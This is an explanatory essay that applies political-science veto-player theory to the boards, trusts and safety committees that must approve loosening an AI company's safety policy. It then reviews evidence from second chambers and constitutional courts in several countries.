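# When Several Approving Bodies Act as One: Congruent Vetoes over AI Safety Policies

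## When an extra veto adds nothing

Companies that develop advanced AI often publish a safety policy, which sets out the tests a new model must pass and the safeguards that must be in place before the company develops the model further or releases it. Each company writes its own policy and can rewrite it. Because commercial pressure may lead a company to weaken its policy over time, some companies require, and some reformers propose, that more than one body approve any loosening (a change that makes the policy less demanding). The usual candidates are the board of directors, an outside trust with a formal role in the company, and a specialist safety committee.

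In a hypothetical company, the board, the committee and the trust must all agree before the company can loosen its safety policy. How many of their vetoes affect the policy depends on what the people in the three bodies want and where they get their beliefs. If the trust would approve everything that the board and the committee approve, the company could abolish the trust's veto and its safety policy would develop exactly as before. Anthropic has bodies of these three kinds, and OpenAI has two boards and a safety committee, though this doesn't establish what each body may block. Political scientists developed this logic to study legislatures, presidents and coalition governments.

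### Veto players and the absorption rule

*Decision Making in Political Systems*, by the political scientist George Tsebelis (1995), compares countries by how easily they can change policy, regardless of whether they are presidential or parliamentary or have one legislative chamber or two. Its basic unit is the veto player, a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. The status quo is the policy that stays in force if no change wins approval. Each veto player has an ideal point, the policy it would choose alone, and prefers policies closer to that point. The winset is the set of policies that every veto player prefers to the status quo. The larger the winset, the more changes are possible, and if it is empty, no change can win approval.

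Adding a veto player can never enlarge the winset, because any policy that satisfies four players also satisfies the first three, but it may leave the winset unchanged. In 1995, Tsebelis covered a narrow case of this with his absorption rule, which counts two legislative chambers with the same political composition as one veto player. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) made the rule general. An added player has no effect if its ideal point lies inside the existing players' unanimity core, even if it differs from each of them. The core, which the paper calls the Pareto set, is the set of policies that nobody can change without making at least one existing player worse off. For two players on a line, the core is the stretch between their ideal points, so a third player whose ideal point lies there adds nothing.

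Suppose the board and the committee both prefer a new policy to the status quo. Anyone who prefers the new policy has an ideal point on its side of the midpoint between the two policies, so the board's and the committee's ideal points are both on that side. A trust whose ideal point lies between theirs is on that side too, and therefore prefers the new policy. Tsebelis gives the same argument for any number of policy dimensions, with a plane in place of the midpoint.

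Tsebelis (2002) points out in *Veto Players* that a count of veto players can mislead unless one also knows how their positions compare.

The European Union's Council of Ministers provides an example of redundant hurdles, although these were several tests on one vote rather than several bodies. Before the Treaty of Nice of 2001, a measure needed a qualified majority of weighted votes. The treaty added two requirements: a majority of the member states had to be in favour, and those states had to hold 62% of the Union's population. Tsebelis (2005), in *The European Convention and the Rome and Brussels IGCS*, reports how many coalitions of governments could pass a measure in a Union of 25 members. Of about 33.6 million possible coalitions, 1,204,448 could pass a measure under the weighted-vote test alone and 1,203,736 under all three tests. The two extra requirements removed 712 coalitions,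 or about 0.06% of those that could win. A later proposal to drop the weighted-vote test, keep the majority of states and set the population share at 60% would have raised the number above 7.5 million, so nearly all of the restriction came from the weighted-vote test. The count shows only how far the requirements overlap because, as Tsebelis concedes, it gives every coalition equal weight and ignores what governments want.

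### A worked example

Safety policies can be placed on a scale of strictness from 0, meaning no demands, to 10. The policy in force is at 8. The board's ideal point is 5, the trust's is 5.5 and the committee's is 6.

The board is 3 away from the status quo, so it prefers any policy between 2 and 8 to it. The trust is 2.5 away and prefers anything between 3 and 8, and the committee is 2 away and prefers anything between 4 and 8. All three therefore prefer any policy between 4 and 8 to the status quo. Removing the trust's veto doesn't change that range, because the trust's position, 5.5, lies inside the core of the other two, which runs from 5 to 6. If the board drafts the change and the other bodies can only accept or refuse it, the board proposes 5 and gets it whether or not the trust has a veto.

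If the trust is at 7 instead, it is 1 away from the status quo of 8 and refuses anything below 6. The winset shrinks to the range from 6 to 8, and the board has to settle for 6. The trust is indifferent between 6 and 8, and by convention an indifferent player says yes. If the trust is at 9, it prefers 8 to every lower number, so no loosening passes.

| Trust's ideal point | Loosenings that all required bodies prefer to 8 | Policy when the board proposes |
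|---|---|---|
| No trust | Between 4 and 8 | 5 |
| 4 | Between 4 and 8 | 5 |
| 5.5 | Between 4 and 8 | 5 |
| 7 | Between 6 and 8 | 6 |
| 9 | None | 8 |

*Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* (Ganghof 2003) gives a formula for the one-dimensional case. A player with ideal point *x* prefers everything between 2*x* − *s* and *s* to the status quo *s*. With the status quo at 8, each body that wants some loosening therefore rejects any policy below 2*x* − 8. This limit is highest for the strictest body, so only that body's veto determines how far policy can be loosened. A trust at 4 lies outside the core of the board and the committee, so Tsebelis would not call it absorbed, but its veto stops no loosening from 8 that the others would accept. It could stop a tightening from some lower starting point.

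By the same formula, the trust narrows the winset once its ideal point is above 6. A trust at 6.3, for instance, raises the floor from 4 to 4.6. The board can still get the 5 it wants, so the resulting policy is the same as before, even though the trust disagrees with the board. The trust changes the result only if its ideal point is above 6.5, halfway between the board's ideal point and the status quo, and it blocks every loosening only at 8 or above.

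Whether a veto is absorbed depends on the bodies' positions, which can change. Suppose that new directors move the board to 2 and the committee follows to 3, while the trust stays at 5.5. Without the trust, the board would now get 2. With it, the board gets 3, because the trust's floor is now the highest, so a veto that had no effect for years now binds. Tsebelis describes something similar in France. A president from the same majority as parliament adds no obstacle to it, but François Mitterrand, facing a majority of the right, refused to sign its ordinances (decrees with the force of law). The majority then passed the same measures as ordinary laws, over which he had no veto. A veto that currently has no effect can therefore be worth keeping, provided that its holder's position does not shift with everyone else's and that the same measures cannot be passed through a procedure that avoids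 the veto.

The effect of a veto also depends on what happens if the bodies don't agree. Tsebelis remarks in both the 1995 article and the 2002 book that "default" would be a more accurate term than "status quo". Suppose the safety policy lapses every year unless all three bodies renew it, and a lapse leaves the company at 0. A trust at 9 could block every loosening when the existing policy stayed in force by default, but now it prefers 5 to a lapse, so the board gets 5. The trust has lost nearly all its power, though its views and its vote are the same.

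### The power to propose

In the example, the board drafted the policy. Tsebelis calls a player who makes take-it-or-leave-it proposals an agenda setter. An agenda setter picks the policy it likes best from those the others will accept. If the committee drafts instead, the result is 6, and if the trust drafts, with its ideal point at 5.5, the result is 5.5. The absorption rule therefore applies only to vetoes, and a trust whose veto is redundant may still shape the policy if it does the drafting. A trust with its ideal point at 7, for example, gets 7 when it drafts and 6 when the board does.

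The drafter may also have no formal vote. Suppose management, whose ideal point is 3, writes the proposal. The lowest number that the board, the trust at 5.5 and the committee all accept is 4, so management proposes 4. All three bodies approve it because 4 is no further from each body's ideal point than 8 is, and the company ends up with a policy looser than any of them would have chosen. Adding more approving bodies with ideal points between 5 and 6 would not raise the result, but a right to amend the proposal would.

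Tsebelis traces the contrast between vetoing and proposing back to Livy, who described the tribunes of the Roman plebs as objects of contempt because they could protest by veto while their opponents held executive power. The proposer's advantage shrinks as the winset shrinks, and when no change can pass, it doesn't matter who drafts the proposal.

Proposal power makes such arrangements hard to judge from outside. If a board prefers 5 but knows the trust stands at 7, it proposes 6, the trust approves, and the minutes record unanimous consent. The minutes would also record unanimous consent if the trust stood at 5.5 and its veto had no effect. A long history of approvals is therefore compatible with a veto that does nothing and with one that changes proposals before the vote. Early drafts of a proposal would help to distinguish the two cases, as would independent evidence of what the members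 think. Ganghof makes a related criticism of research on veto players in general. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so researchers infer them from behaviour, often the same behaviour they want to explain. If they have enough freedom in making those inferences, they can fit a story about vetoes to almost any outcome.

### A committee made up of directors

The 1995 rule on redundant vetoes applies only to bodies of identical composition. A safety committee of two or three board members can differ considerably from the full board, so the rule does not necessarily make the committee's veto redundant, even though all its members already vote on the board.

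For example, a board of seven directors with ideal points 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 8 and 9 might vote by majority on loosening a policy from 8 to 5. A director prefers 5 to 8 if her ideal point is below 6.5, so five of the seven vote in favour and the board approves. A committee of two directors must also approve. If its members are the directors at 8 and 9, both refuse and the proposal fails, even though the board outvoted them. If its members are the director at 4 and one of the directors at 5, both agree, and the second approval is a formality.

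On a single scale, a body that decides by majority behaves like its median member, so this board acts like one person at 5. What the committee adds depends on the position of its own decisive member, which depends on who appoints the committee and by what vote. If the board appoints it by majority vote, that majority can choose people close to 5. The committee's own voting rule also matters. If its members are at 5, 6 and 8, a committee that decides by majority approves the move to 5 over the objection of its strictest member, while one that requires unanimity blocks it. Overlapping membership is therefore weak evidence that the committee's veto is redundant, because it doesn't show which members can stop a change.

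### Vetoes and consultation rights

A consultation right is a right to be heard before a decision, without the power to stop it, and it has no effect in the model. If the trust at 9 has a consultation right instead of a veto, the board and the committee can agree on anything from 4 to 8, as if the trust did not exist, and the board gets 5. The result is the same if the trust is at 5.5 and holds a full veto. In his 1995 article, Tsebelis therefore leaves out of his count both upper chambers that have no veto over the lower chamber and those that have one but share the lower chamber's majority.

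The equivalence holds only as long as nobody learns anything, because a consulted trust can tell the board something it did not know, and the directors may then want a different policy. Tsebelis mentions writers who credit upper chambers with "authority" rather than power, and attribute it to the chambers' considered opinions and their distance from the political conflicts of the lower house. On that view, an adviser with its own sources and an unwelcome opinion could affect a safety policy more than a like-minded body with a veto. But the board could also ignore the adviser every time, and the adviser would have no remedy. A dormant veto can also take effect when the other bodies change their minds, as it did once the board moved to 2, while a consultation right remains advisory.

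### Where congruence comes from

Congruence is the closeness of two bodies' preferences. In his 1995 article, Tsebelis looks at electoral systems as a possible source of it, admits that this settles little, and takes it as given. For bodies inside and around a company, four things seem likely to affect congruence: who appoints the members, who funds the body, where it gets its information, and the culture in which its members have spent their careers.

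Ganghof's distinction between goals and beliefs offers a way to sort these influences. Few people want a particular safety policy for its own sake. Their preferences over policies depend on their goals and on their beliefs about what each policy would bring about. The goals may concern the state of the world or their own position, such as keeping a seat. Appointers and funding mainly affect goals, and so preferences in the ordinary sense. Information affects beliefs, and so judgement, while culture affects both goals and beliefs.

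Appointers have the most direct influence, because they can pick people who already agree with them, and a member who wants another term has a reason to keep agreeing. Tsebelis applies this reasoning to constitutional judges, whom he expects to be absorbed, as a rule, when the parties that hold vetoes choose them. Ganghof doubts that selection is so exact. Appointers often know a candidate's broad aims but little about the policies she would derive from them, and once in office she works under constraints the appointers do not share. The same could happen in a company, where a trustee may want the same future as the directors but stricter tests, because only the directors have to weigh testing against revenue.

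Funding affects a body's incentives. If its budget, fees or assets depend on the company's revenue, it loses money when a strict policy delays a product, regardless of who appointed its members. Funding also affects its judgement, because a body without its own budget can hardly hire its own experts and has to rely on the company's.

People who want different things can still agree because they rely on the same information. Suppose a cautious trust and a commercially minded board both read the same memo, in which staff mistakenly conclude that a safeguard is no longer necessary. Both approve removing it, and the trust's caution does not help because it has seen no sign of danger.

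Culture is the hardest of the four to define precisely. People who have worked in the same few firms and read the same things tend to agree on how much risk is normal, which is a matter of preference, and on which warnings to take seriously, which is a matter of judgement. The arguments about funding and culture explain how each could lead approving bodies to make the same decisions, but how strongly either operates in a given company is an empirical question.

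### Correlated judgement

In the spatial model every body knows what a policy will do. To isolate the effect of shared beliefs, drop the disagreement over goals altogether and assume that all the bodies want to refuse bad changes but sometimes fail to recognise one. Let each wrongly approve a bad change with probability *p*. With probability *c* all of them share one judgement, for example because they rely on the same analysis, and with probability 1 − *c* each judges independently. The probability that all *n* bodies approve the bad change is then

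*cp* + (1 − *c*)*p*ⁿ

The term *cp* covers the cases in which the bodies share one judgement, so adding more bodies does not reduce the risk. The other term covers the cases in which they judge independently, so each additional body multiplies the risk by *p*. Under these assumptions, *c* is also the correlation coefficient between any two bodies' errors.

Set *p* at 0.3 and *c* at 0.8. These are illustrative values, chosen to show the mechanism, and not estimates for any company.

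| Number of bodies | Independent (*c* = 0) | *c* = 0.4 | *c* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.090 | 0.174 | 0.258 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.136 | 0.245 |
| Very many | 0 | 0.120 | 0.240 |

A second independent body cuts the risk of approving a bad change from 0.3 to 0.09. If the second body instead shares the first one's judgement four times out of five (*c* = 0.8), the risk falls only to 0.258, and a third such body brings it to 0.245. However many more the company adds, the risk never falls below 0.24. Once one body has approved a bad change, a second has an 86% chance of approving it too, compared with 30% if they judged independently. Halving *c* reduces the risk far more than adding bodies. For example, two bodies with *c* at 0.4 let through fewer bad changes than a hundred with *c* at 0.8.

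A company that makes its bodies more independent should expect them to refuse more good changes as well as more bad ones. If each body wrongly refuses a good change with probability 0.1, three independent bodies will stop about 27% of good changes, while three bodies with *c* at 0.8 will stop about 13%.

Preference and judgement need different repairs, and repairing one may not repair the other. New appointers may give the company a trust at 9 that still reads only the staff's memoranda. A separate research budget may give it a well-informed trust at 5.5, which will spot a mistaken claim about a safeguard but still knowingly approve whatever loosening the board and the committee both want.

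### Limits of the model

Absorption is rarer when a safety policy covers more than one subject, as real policies do. With two subjects, the core of two bodies is only the line between their ideal points, and a third body's ideal point will seldom fall exactly on it. Suppose a company has one scale for testing and another for public disclosure, with the status quo at 8 on both. The board wants 5 on each, the committee wants 6 on testing and 5 on disclosure, and the trust wants 5.5 on testing and 9 on disclosure. If testing were the only subject, the trust's veto would add nothing, because its ideal point lies between the other two. With both subjects in play, the trust blocks a package that the board and committee would accept, one that takes both scales to 5. That package is about 4 units from the trust's ideal point, while the status quo is only 2.7 units away. The trust would accept a cut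 in testing to 5 that left disclosure at 8.

The calculation assumes that every body gives both subjects equal weight. Ganghof notes that much depends on this assumption and on another, that the players make no side payments. Without these assumptions, almost nothing general follows from the number of veto players, since even a large number of them could agree easily if they cared about different things. A board that cares mostly about testing could win over a trust that cares mostly about disclosure by offering more disclosure, and they would then pass a loosening that one would not expect from either scale alone.

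Deals can also involve issues outside the policy. In the 2002 book, Tsebelis excludes cases in which a player accepts an unwelcome change in return for a promise that it will get its way on another issue later, because allowing such bargains makes almost any outcome possible. That is sensible in a theory, but a company can't rely on it, because its board, trust and committee may deal with one another for years over budgets, appointments and launches. A trust at 9 might accept a looser policy in exchange for something it wants more.

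Majority rule within a body also complicates the model, because the median member is decisive only when all the choices lie on a single scale. With several subjects, one majority of directors may prefer policy A to B, another B to C and a third C to A, so the board has no ideal point in the strict sense. Tsebelis uses an approximation instead. Every such body has a small central region, and if its radius is *r* and the status quo lies at distance *d* from its centre, then everything the body could approve lies within *d* + 2*r* of that centre. A divided board is therefore somewhat more open to change than a single person with the same central position, and it can approve small loosenings even where the model with individuals allows none. A rule that requires a majority of all members has the opposite effect when some are absent, as Tsebelis shows for the European Parliament. If a board of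 seven needs four votes and two members recuse themselves, four of the remaining five must agree.

The standard theory also assumes that a veto player accepts any gain, however small. Ganghof, drawing on joint work with Thomas Bräuninger, relaxes this assumption with a "sacrifice ratio", which is the greatest distance from its ideal point that a player will accept, divided by the distance from that point to the status quo. He developed it for opposition parties that expect to lose votes if they help a government, but it fits a safety body reasonably well. In the worked example, the trust at 7 has a ratio of 1 and accepts 6. If its members expected public blame for every loosening they approved, the ratio might be 0.6, and they would refuse anything below 6.4. If they feared a quarrel with the board, it might be 1.5, and they would accept 5.5 even though they consider it worse than no change,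 so the trust's strict ideal point would do less to limit loosening.

Finally, the model holds preferences fixed, which Ganghof shows can be a mistake. After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, many other governments came under pressure to cut theirs, and Mark Hallerberg and Scott Basinger found that governments with several veto players cut less. Ganghof disputes this, arguing that the shock changed what finance ministers on both the left and the right believed about taxes, and should have changed the minds of the other veto players in each country too. His evidence suggests that it did, so the number of veto players ceased to matter. A rival's product launch could likewise change the preferences of a company's board, trust and committee within a week, so that it no longer mattered how many of them held a veto.

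The company's own past decisions may have a similar but slower effect. In the earlier example, the trust at 7 held the board's first loosening to 6. If no one's views change, the policy stays at 6, because the trust and the committee both refuse to go lower. But if both have come to regard 5.5 as about right after an uneventful year at 6, they will accept 5, so on its second attempt the board gets the policy it has wanted all along.

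## Second chambers and constitutional courts

In *The Federalist 62*, a February 1788 newspaper essay defending the proposed United States Constitution, James Madison argued that a Senate would double the public's security, because politicians who planned "usurpation or perfidy" would have to win over two bodies instead of one. Such collusion, he wrote, becomes less likely "in proportion to the dissimilarity in the genius [character] of the two bodies". The Constitution made the two chambers differ in several ways. Senators would have to be at least 30 years old and citizens for nine years, compared with 25 and seven for members of the House of Representatives. State legislatures would choose them, each state would have an equal vote, and senators would be fewer and serve longer.

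Madison wanted the two chambers to differ only in ways that would still allow "a due harmony in all proper measures", and he conceded that requiring both a majority of the people and a majority of the states could do harm as well as good. He also favoured a Senate because even well-meaning legislators made mistakes when they served briefly and came from private occupations. He blamed many of America's troubles on blunders that came from "the heads rather than the hearts" of most lawmakers. To guard against these errors of judgement, he relied on senators' longer terms and closer study of the laws. He linked dissimilarity only to the protection against collusion, which is a problem of preferences.

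### Lijphart's two tests

In the 1980s, the political scientist Arend Lijphart classified second chambers by two tests: whether the two chambers have equal authority, which he called symmetry, and whether different constituencies select them, which he called incongruence (Brown and Garlick 2023, *Bicameralism Hinges on Legislative Professionalism*). A second chamber that meets both tests is strong, one that meets neither is weak, and one that meets only one is in between.

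Lijphart's incongruence describes how the chambers are chosen, but two chambers with different electorates can still want the same laws. Michael Cutrone and Nolan McCarty therefore proposed in 2006 to measure the ideological distance between the chambers. In their model of a single chamber, no one can change a policy that lies between the positions of the chamber's median member and the majority party's median member. A second chamber adds two more medians, and it affects legislation only if they widen this range. If they fall inside it, two chambers produce nearly the same laws as one, which is the absorption rule applied to a slightly different set of players.

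### Italy and the Netherlands

Italy's Senate easily passes Lijphart's test of power, since it has an absolute veto over legislation and can dismiss the government. For most of the period since 1955, however, each party's strength has been similar in both chambers. Ganghof and Eppner (2016), in *Equilibrium Veto Players*, measured this similarity at 49 government formations. For each one, they listed every combination of parties that could have governed and checked whether it had a majority in both chambers or in neither. On average, 96% of the combinations met this condition. A coalition that controlled the Chamber of Deputies therefore nearly always controlled the Senate as well, and party discipline kept its members in the two chambers voting together.

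The similarity declined in later years, and powers the Senate had always held began to matter. After the 2006 election, Romano Prodi's coalition had a secure majority in the Chamber but a very thin one in the Senate. In January 2008 his government won a confidence vote in the Chamber but lost one in the Senate the next day, which forced him to resign.

The Dutch upper house has an absolute veto too, and its average score is 0.93. Ganghof and Eppner report that it usually agrees with the lower house and that the exceptions came mainly when a party was split. In 1976 the upper house vetoed a bill to allow abortion that split the Christian Democrats, and in 1999 it vetoed a form of direct democracy that split the liberal VVD. A measure based on party seats doesn't capture disagreement within parties, so a high score makes a veto unlikely but still possible.

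Party leaders have a reason to prevent such splits, because public quarrels between a party's members blur what it stands for. *Bicameralism and the Logic of Party Organization* (2014) proposes that parties in two-chamber systems respond by centralising candidate selection, so that members of both chambers depend on the same leaders for their seats. The article tests this on 66 parties in 11 parliamentary democracies. If the argument is right, parties will work to make the two chambers agree even though the constitution separates them.

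### Germany and Australia

Germany's state governments send delegations to the second chamber, the Bundesrat, which has an absolute veto over most important legislation. Because states hold their elections at different times, the Bundesrat's party composition has changed an average of 4.4 times during each term of the Bundestag, the directly elected chamber. The Bundesrat's average score on Ganghof and Eppner's measure is 0.71, the lowest of the eight veto institutions they compare. The federal government's parties have sometimes had a majority in the Bundesrat, and at other times the opposition has been able to block them. In 1997, for example, the Social Democrats, who were in opposition in the Bundestag, used their strength among the states to stop Helmut Kohl's income tax reform.

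The opposition cannot always count on its state governments. Each state's delegation to the Bundesrat has to vote as a bloc, and many states have coalition governments that include parties from both sides of the Bundestag. If the coalition partners disagree about a federal bill, the delegation usually abstains. Ganghof and Eppner argue that this weakens national party leaders' control and makes the Bundesrat less of an obstacle. But a bill needs an absolute majority there, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against it. The bloc rule can therefore also deprive the government of votes it needs.

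Ganghof noted in 2003 that parties' incentives may matter as much as their policies. A large opposition party that hopes to win the next election can gain from a government's failure, and so may refuse a bill that it would otherwise accept. In Australia, smaller parties and independents have held the balance of power in the Senate since 1962, except between 1976 and 1981. They hold it because the Senate uses a different electoral system from the House of Representatives, where they win almost no seats. Since they have no prospect of forming a government, they have little to gain by making one fail. They mostly revise bills and try to avoid a reputation for obstruction. The Senate's average score, 0.76, is nearly as low as the Bundesrat's, so its members differ from the House majority, but they have no electoral motive to block everything.

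### Party control in the United States

Madison expected members of each branch of government to defend its powers against the others. Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes disputed this in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2006). According to NYU Law's *A Theory of Government Reenvisioned*, they argue that government is driven mainly by competition between parties rather than branches. When control is divided, rival parties hold the separate vetoes, but when one party holds both the presidency and Congress, its members share an interest in the president's success, so formally separate vetoes give little protection.

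The Senate's power to reject Supreme Court nominees illustrates the difference. In 2016 a Republican majority refused to hold a hearing for Merrick Garland, whom the Democratic president Barack Obama had nominated in March. In 2020 a Republican majority with the same formal power took about a month to confirm Amy Coney Barrett, the nominee of a Republican president.

Congressional investigations follow a similar pattern. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* cites Watergate, the Church Committee's 1975 inquiry into domestic spying and the Iran-Contra hearings. In each case, a Democratic Congress investigated a Republican administration. The president's opponents also controlled the House when it impeached Andrew Johnson in 1868, Bill Clinton in 1998, and Donald Trump in 2019 and 2021. But a list of famous cases can't show how often a divided government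 fails to check abuses or how often a president's own party restrains him in private.

Elinson, in *The Merits of Faction*, objects that party control is an incomplete guide because divisions within parties also matter. In 2018, for example, Democrats controlled both chambers of the Massachusetts legislature, but the Senate failed to approve a horse-racing bill that the House had passed, and racing temporarily became illegal. According to Brown and Garlick, the Senate President was retaliating against the Speaker of the House, whose district had the state's largest racing venue, because the House had not acted on one of the Senate's priorities. For decades the Senate had also resisted the House's wish to make employers offer health insurance, until the chambers settled their differences in 2006. Two bodies controlled by one party can thus develop separate interests, though a veto used for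 bargaining may have little to do with the merits of the bill.

### Measuring the effect of disagreement

Brown and Garlick looked for a general effect of disagreement between chambers in 186,453 bills from 44 American state legislatures between 2009 and 2018. They calculated the share of bills passed by one chamber that the other then approved. The average for a two-year period in a state was 73.4%. They measured disagreement both by whether different parties controlled the chambers and by how far apart the chambers' median members stood on an ideological scale.

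Disagreement reduced the approval rate by less than Lijphart's theory would suggest. When different parties controlled the chambers, the rate was about 5 to 6 percentage points lower, depending on how the model measured legislators' resources. That estimate was statistically significant in two of three models, on a one-tailed test. An increase of two standard deviations in ideological distance lowered the predicted rate by 2.0 to 3.5 points, but the estimates for ideological distance were not significant in any model. Brown and Garlick conclude that they cannot reject the hypothesis that disagreement has no effect.

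The data could hide a larger effect of the veto for several reasons. Different parties controlled the chambers in only 9% of the observations, which leaves few cases to learn from. The approval rate also covers only bills that one chamber has already passed. If that chamber's leaders expect the other chamber to refuse a bill, they may change it or never bring it to a vote, and the approval rate does not capture this effect. Many state laws concern matters on which the parties hardly differ, so a veto that blocked only the most contested bills would barely change the average rate.

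*Party System Congruence and Bicameralism*, by Kim, Hicken and Kollman (2025), looks at government spending across countries instead of the fate of bills. It measures how similar the parties' strength is in the two chambers and, separately, whether the parties in each chamber draw their support from the whole country or from particular regions. These two kinds of similarity can push spending in opposite directions when the chambers have equal powers, but neither matters much when the upper chamber is weak. The veto model predicts this result for weak chambers, since a body that can't block a budget has little influence on it even if its members disagree.

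Ganghof's criticism of veto-player research applies to much of this work. Researchers often use experts' opinions or party programmes to place parties on a general left-right scale. Such a scale may capture a party's broad aims fairly well, but it is a poor guide to what the party wants on a particular subject, such as corporate tax. This weakens the evidence from Tsebelis's own test on labour laws, which found that the most ideologically diverse governments passed about one significant labour law fewer than single-party governments did. The result is no longer statistically significant without four exceptional governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom. Three of the four lasted unusually long, which gave them more time to pass laws. Ganghof also doubts that the test could have counted against the theory. If it had failed, researchers would probably have blamed the crude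 measure of preferences, so its success is weak support for the theory.

Brown and Garlick's ideological scores usefully place legislators from all 50 states on one scale, but they describe each legislator's general position. Two chambers can have similar scores and still disagree about a specific issue such as horse racing. The weak result for ideological distance therefore doesn't show that disagreement over a particular bill has little effect on that bill.

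### Can a like-minded chamber help?

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham considered a second chamber useless if it represented the same people as the first. James Wilson, who took part in Pennsylvania's debate over whether to adopt one, disagreed. He argued that two chambers with the same constituents could gather and use information better than one, as Law & Liberty's *Blind Tradition?* recounts. Similarly, firms sometimes assign two teams to the same problem because people who work apart tend to start from different ideas.

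Rogers (2001) put this argument into a game-theoretic model in *An Informational Rationale for Congruent Bicameralism*. The two chambers in the model have identical preferences but are uncertain about the consequences of a law. They are also "acoustically separated", so each deliberates out of the other's hearing. Rogers shows that the interaction between two such chambers can produce better legislation than a single chamber would. The veto model leaves out this benefit because everyone in it already knows what each policy will do.

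George Tsebelis and Jeannette Money argue in *Bicameralism* (1997) that a second chamber can have effects even when it is weak or politically close to the first. They distinguish its political role, representing different interests, from its role in improving laws that both chambers want improved. A chamber that can only delay a bill may still win concessions, because a government in a hurry will give something up to avoid waiting. A like-minded chamber has little reason to use delay for bargaining, but the delay can still give both chambers time to find a mistake.

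How many mistakes the two chambers find depends on how many bills the second examines for itself. Suppose each chamber misses 30% of the bad bills it examines, and the second examines only some of the bills it receives and accepts the first chamber's verdict on the rest. The share it doesn't examine is then *c* in the formula for correlated judgement.

| Share of bills the second chamber examines for itself | Probability that a bad bill passes both |
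|---|---|
| None | 0.300 |
| 20% | 0.258 |
| 50% | 0.195 |
| All | 0.090 |

Even the last row assumes that the two chambers' mistakes are unrelated. If both rely on the same lobbyist's account of a bill, a full second examination may repeat the error. The chambers may also free ride, each taking less care because it expects the other to catch mistakes, a danger that Law & Liberty notes Wilson overlooked. If this raised each chamber's failure rate from 30% to 50%, two independent chambers would let through 25% of bad bills, only slightly fewer than the 30% that one careful chamber would. If it raised the rate above about 55%, the two chambers would do worse than one careful chamber.

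A second chamber may add little scrutiny, as in the Utah Legislature. Its annual session has 33 working days, it passes about 462 bills a year, and its members have no personal staff. Brown and Garlick estimate that a typical successful bill gets 4.2 minutes of floor time in the chamber where it began and 2.2 minutes in the other, excluding the vote. Utah's Senate normally requires two votes on a bill, at least a day apart, but it held only one on 58% of the House bills that became law and 33% of the Senate bills that did. Brown and Garlick call this "parallel bicameralism" because the chambers divide the work instead of checking each other.

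Their wider results suggest the capacity to examine bills matters more than ideological distance. They measured capacity by session length, total spending per legislator, and an index combining session length, pay and staffing. A two-standard-deviation increase in capacity reduced the predicted approval rate by about 9 to 12 percentage points. When they separated the components, only session length had a clear effect. They found no sign that capacity mattered more when the chambers disagreed, which fits Rogers's argument that even like-minded legislators may reject a bill once they have studied it. But a lower approval rate doesn't prove that the laws were better, because they did not assess the quality of the failed bills, and a chamber could also use extra time to pursue quarrels, as Massachusetts did.

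Two chambers need not reduce the total number of laws either. If both can initiate bills, the second can propose laws as well as block them, and *The Impact of Bicameralism on Legislative Production* (Rogers 2003) challenges the usual assumption that adding a second chamber makes a legislature pass fewer laws. Two chambers can also disadvantage voters by shifting blame to each other. Centinel, a pseudonymous opponent of the proposed Constitution, raised this objection, which Law & Liberty's *Centinel's Argument Against Bicameralism* explains. Even like-minded chambers can shift blame this way, because each can point out that the other approved the law too.

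### Constitutional courts

A constitutional court can strike down laws that a parliament has passed. Tsebelis nevertheless expects most such courts to be absorbed, because the parties that hold vetoes over legislation usually appoint the judges. In *The German Constitutional Court as Veto Player*, Hönnige, Engst and colleagues use the court's composition and decisions to test a stronger version of this claim, that courts are always absorbed. They find that courts usually are not, because the parties with vetoes seldom choose the whole court and judges often remain in office after those parties lose power.

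Germany's rules illustrate both reasons. The Bundestag and the Bundesrat each elect half of the Federal Constitutional Court's 16 judges, and each election needs a two-thirds majority. A government rarely has that many votes, so it has to accept some of the opposition's preferred candidates. Judges serve a single 12-year term, compared with four years for the Bundestag.

Suppose that two governing parties stand at 3 and 5 on a scale from left to right and choose a judge at 4. Because the judge lies between them, she would not block any change that both wanted. An election then brings in a coalition of parties at 7 and 8, which wants to move a law from 4 to 7. The judge is still in office and still prefers the existing law to any version further to the right, so her veto, which was absorbed under the old coalition, is now effective. If the old coalition returns, her veto will be absorbed again.

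This example assumes that the judge simply votes for the policy she likes best. But judges also face different constraints from the politicians who appoint them, so the two can disagree even while those politicians are in power, as Ganghof's example of German tax policy shows. German politicians and judges both support the principle that different kinds of income should be taxed equally. Politicians also have to balance the budget, win elections and avoid harming the economy, so they nearly always favour unequal taxes. The Constitutional Court has to ask which taxes are legally defensible, and may therefore insist on equality. In June 1995, for instance, it ruled that the wealth tax was unconstitutional because it valued land and buildings far more leniently than other assets. Parliament did not reform the tax, and Germany has not collected it since 1997.

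This kind of disagreement can survive even when a government chooses every judge. But a court can act only when someone brings a case, and only on constitutional grounds, so a judge who thinks a lawful policy unwise cannot veto it. The findings of Hönnige and colleagues on appointment and tenure show why judges may stand outside the governing parties' core, but not how often they block a law.

### How governments respond to a restrictive veto

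A government in conflict with another body can choose coalition partners who already control that body, or it can try to weaken or abolish it. Ganghof and Eppner studied both responses in 21 democracies between 1955 and 2015. They began with a six-item index of how much a veto institution restricts governments, apart from its formal power to block laws. An institution scores higher if, for example, it can dismiss the cabinet, if the government cannot dissolve it, or if it gives a minority a veto instead of deciding by majority. Every institution in the study scored either 2 or 4.

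In 430 cases of government formation, a possible coalition was about 2.5 times as likely to take office if it controlled a restrictive veto institution, other things being equal. The figure fell to 1.8 when Ganghof and Eppner accounted for incumbents' advantages and pre-election alliances. Control of a less restrictive institution made no clear difference. A restrictive second chamber may therefore block very little because the parties have already formed a government it will accept, and counting its vetoes would understate its influence on who governs.

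Ganghof and Eppner argue that restrictive institutions are more likely to lose their power through reform unless high congruence, by which they mean similar party majorities, keeps them from obstructing the government. Only eight institutions had a strong enough veto to test this argument.

| Institution | Restrictiveness | Average congruence | Major reform by 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian Senate | High | 0.97 | Lost its absolute veto in 1995 |
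| Italian Senate | High | 0.96 | None |
| Dutch upper house | High | 0.93 | None |
| Swedish upper house | High | 0.91 | Abolished in 1970 |
| Japanese upper house | High | 0.90 | None |
| Australian Senate | Low | 0.76 | None |
| Finnish minority veto | High | 0.75 | Abolished in the late 1980s |
| German Bundesrat | Low | 0.71 | None |

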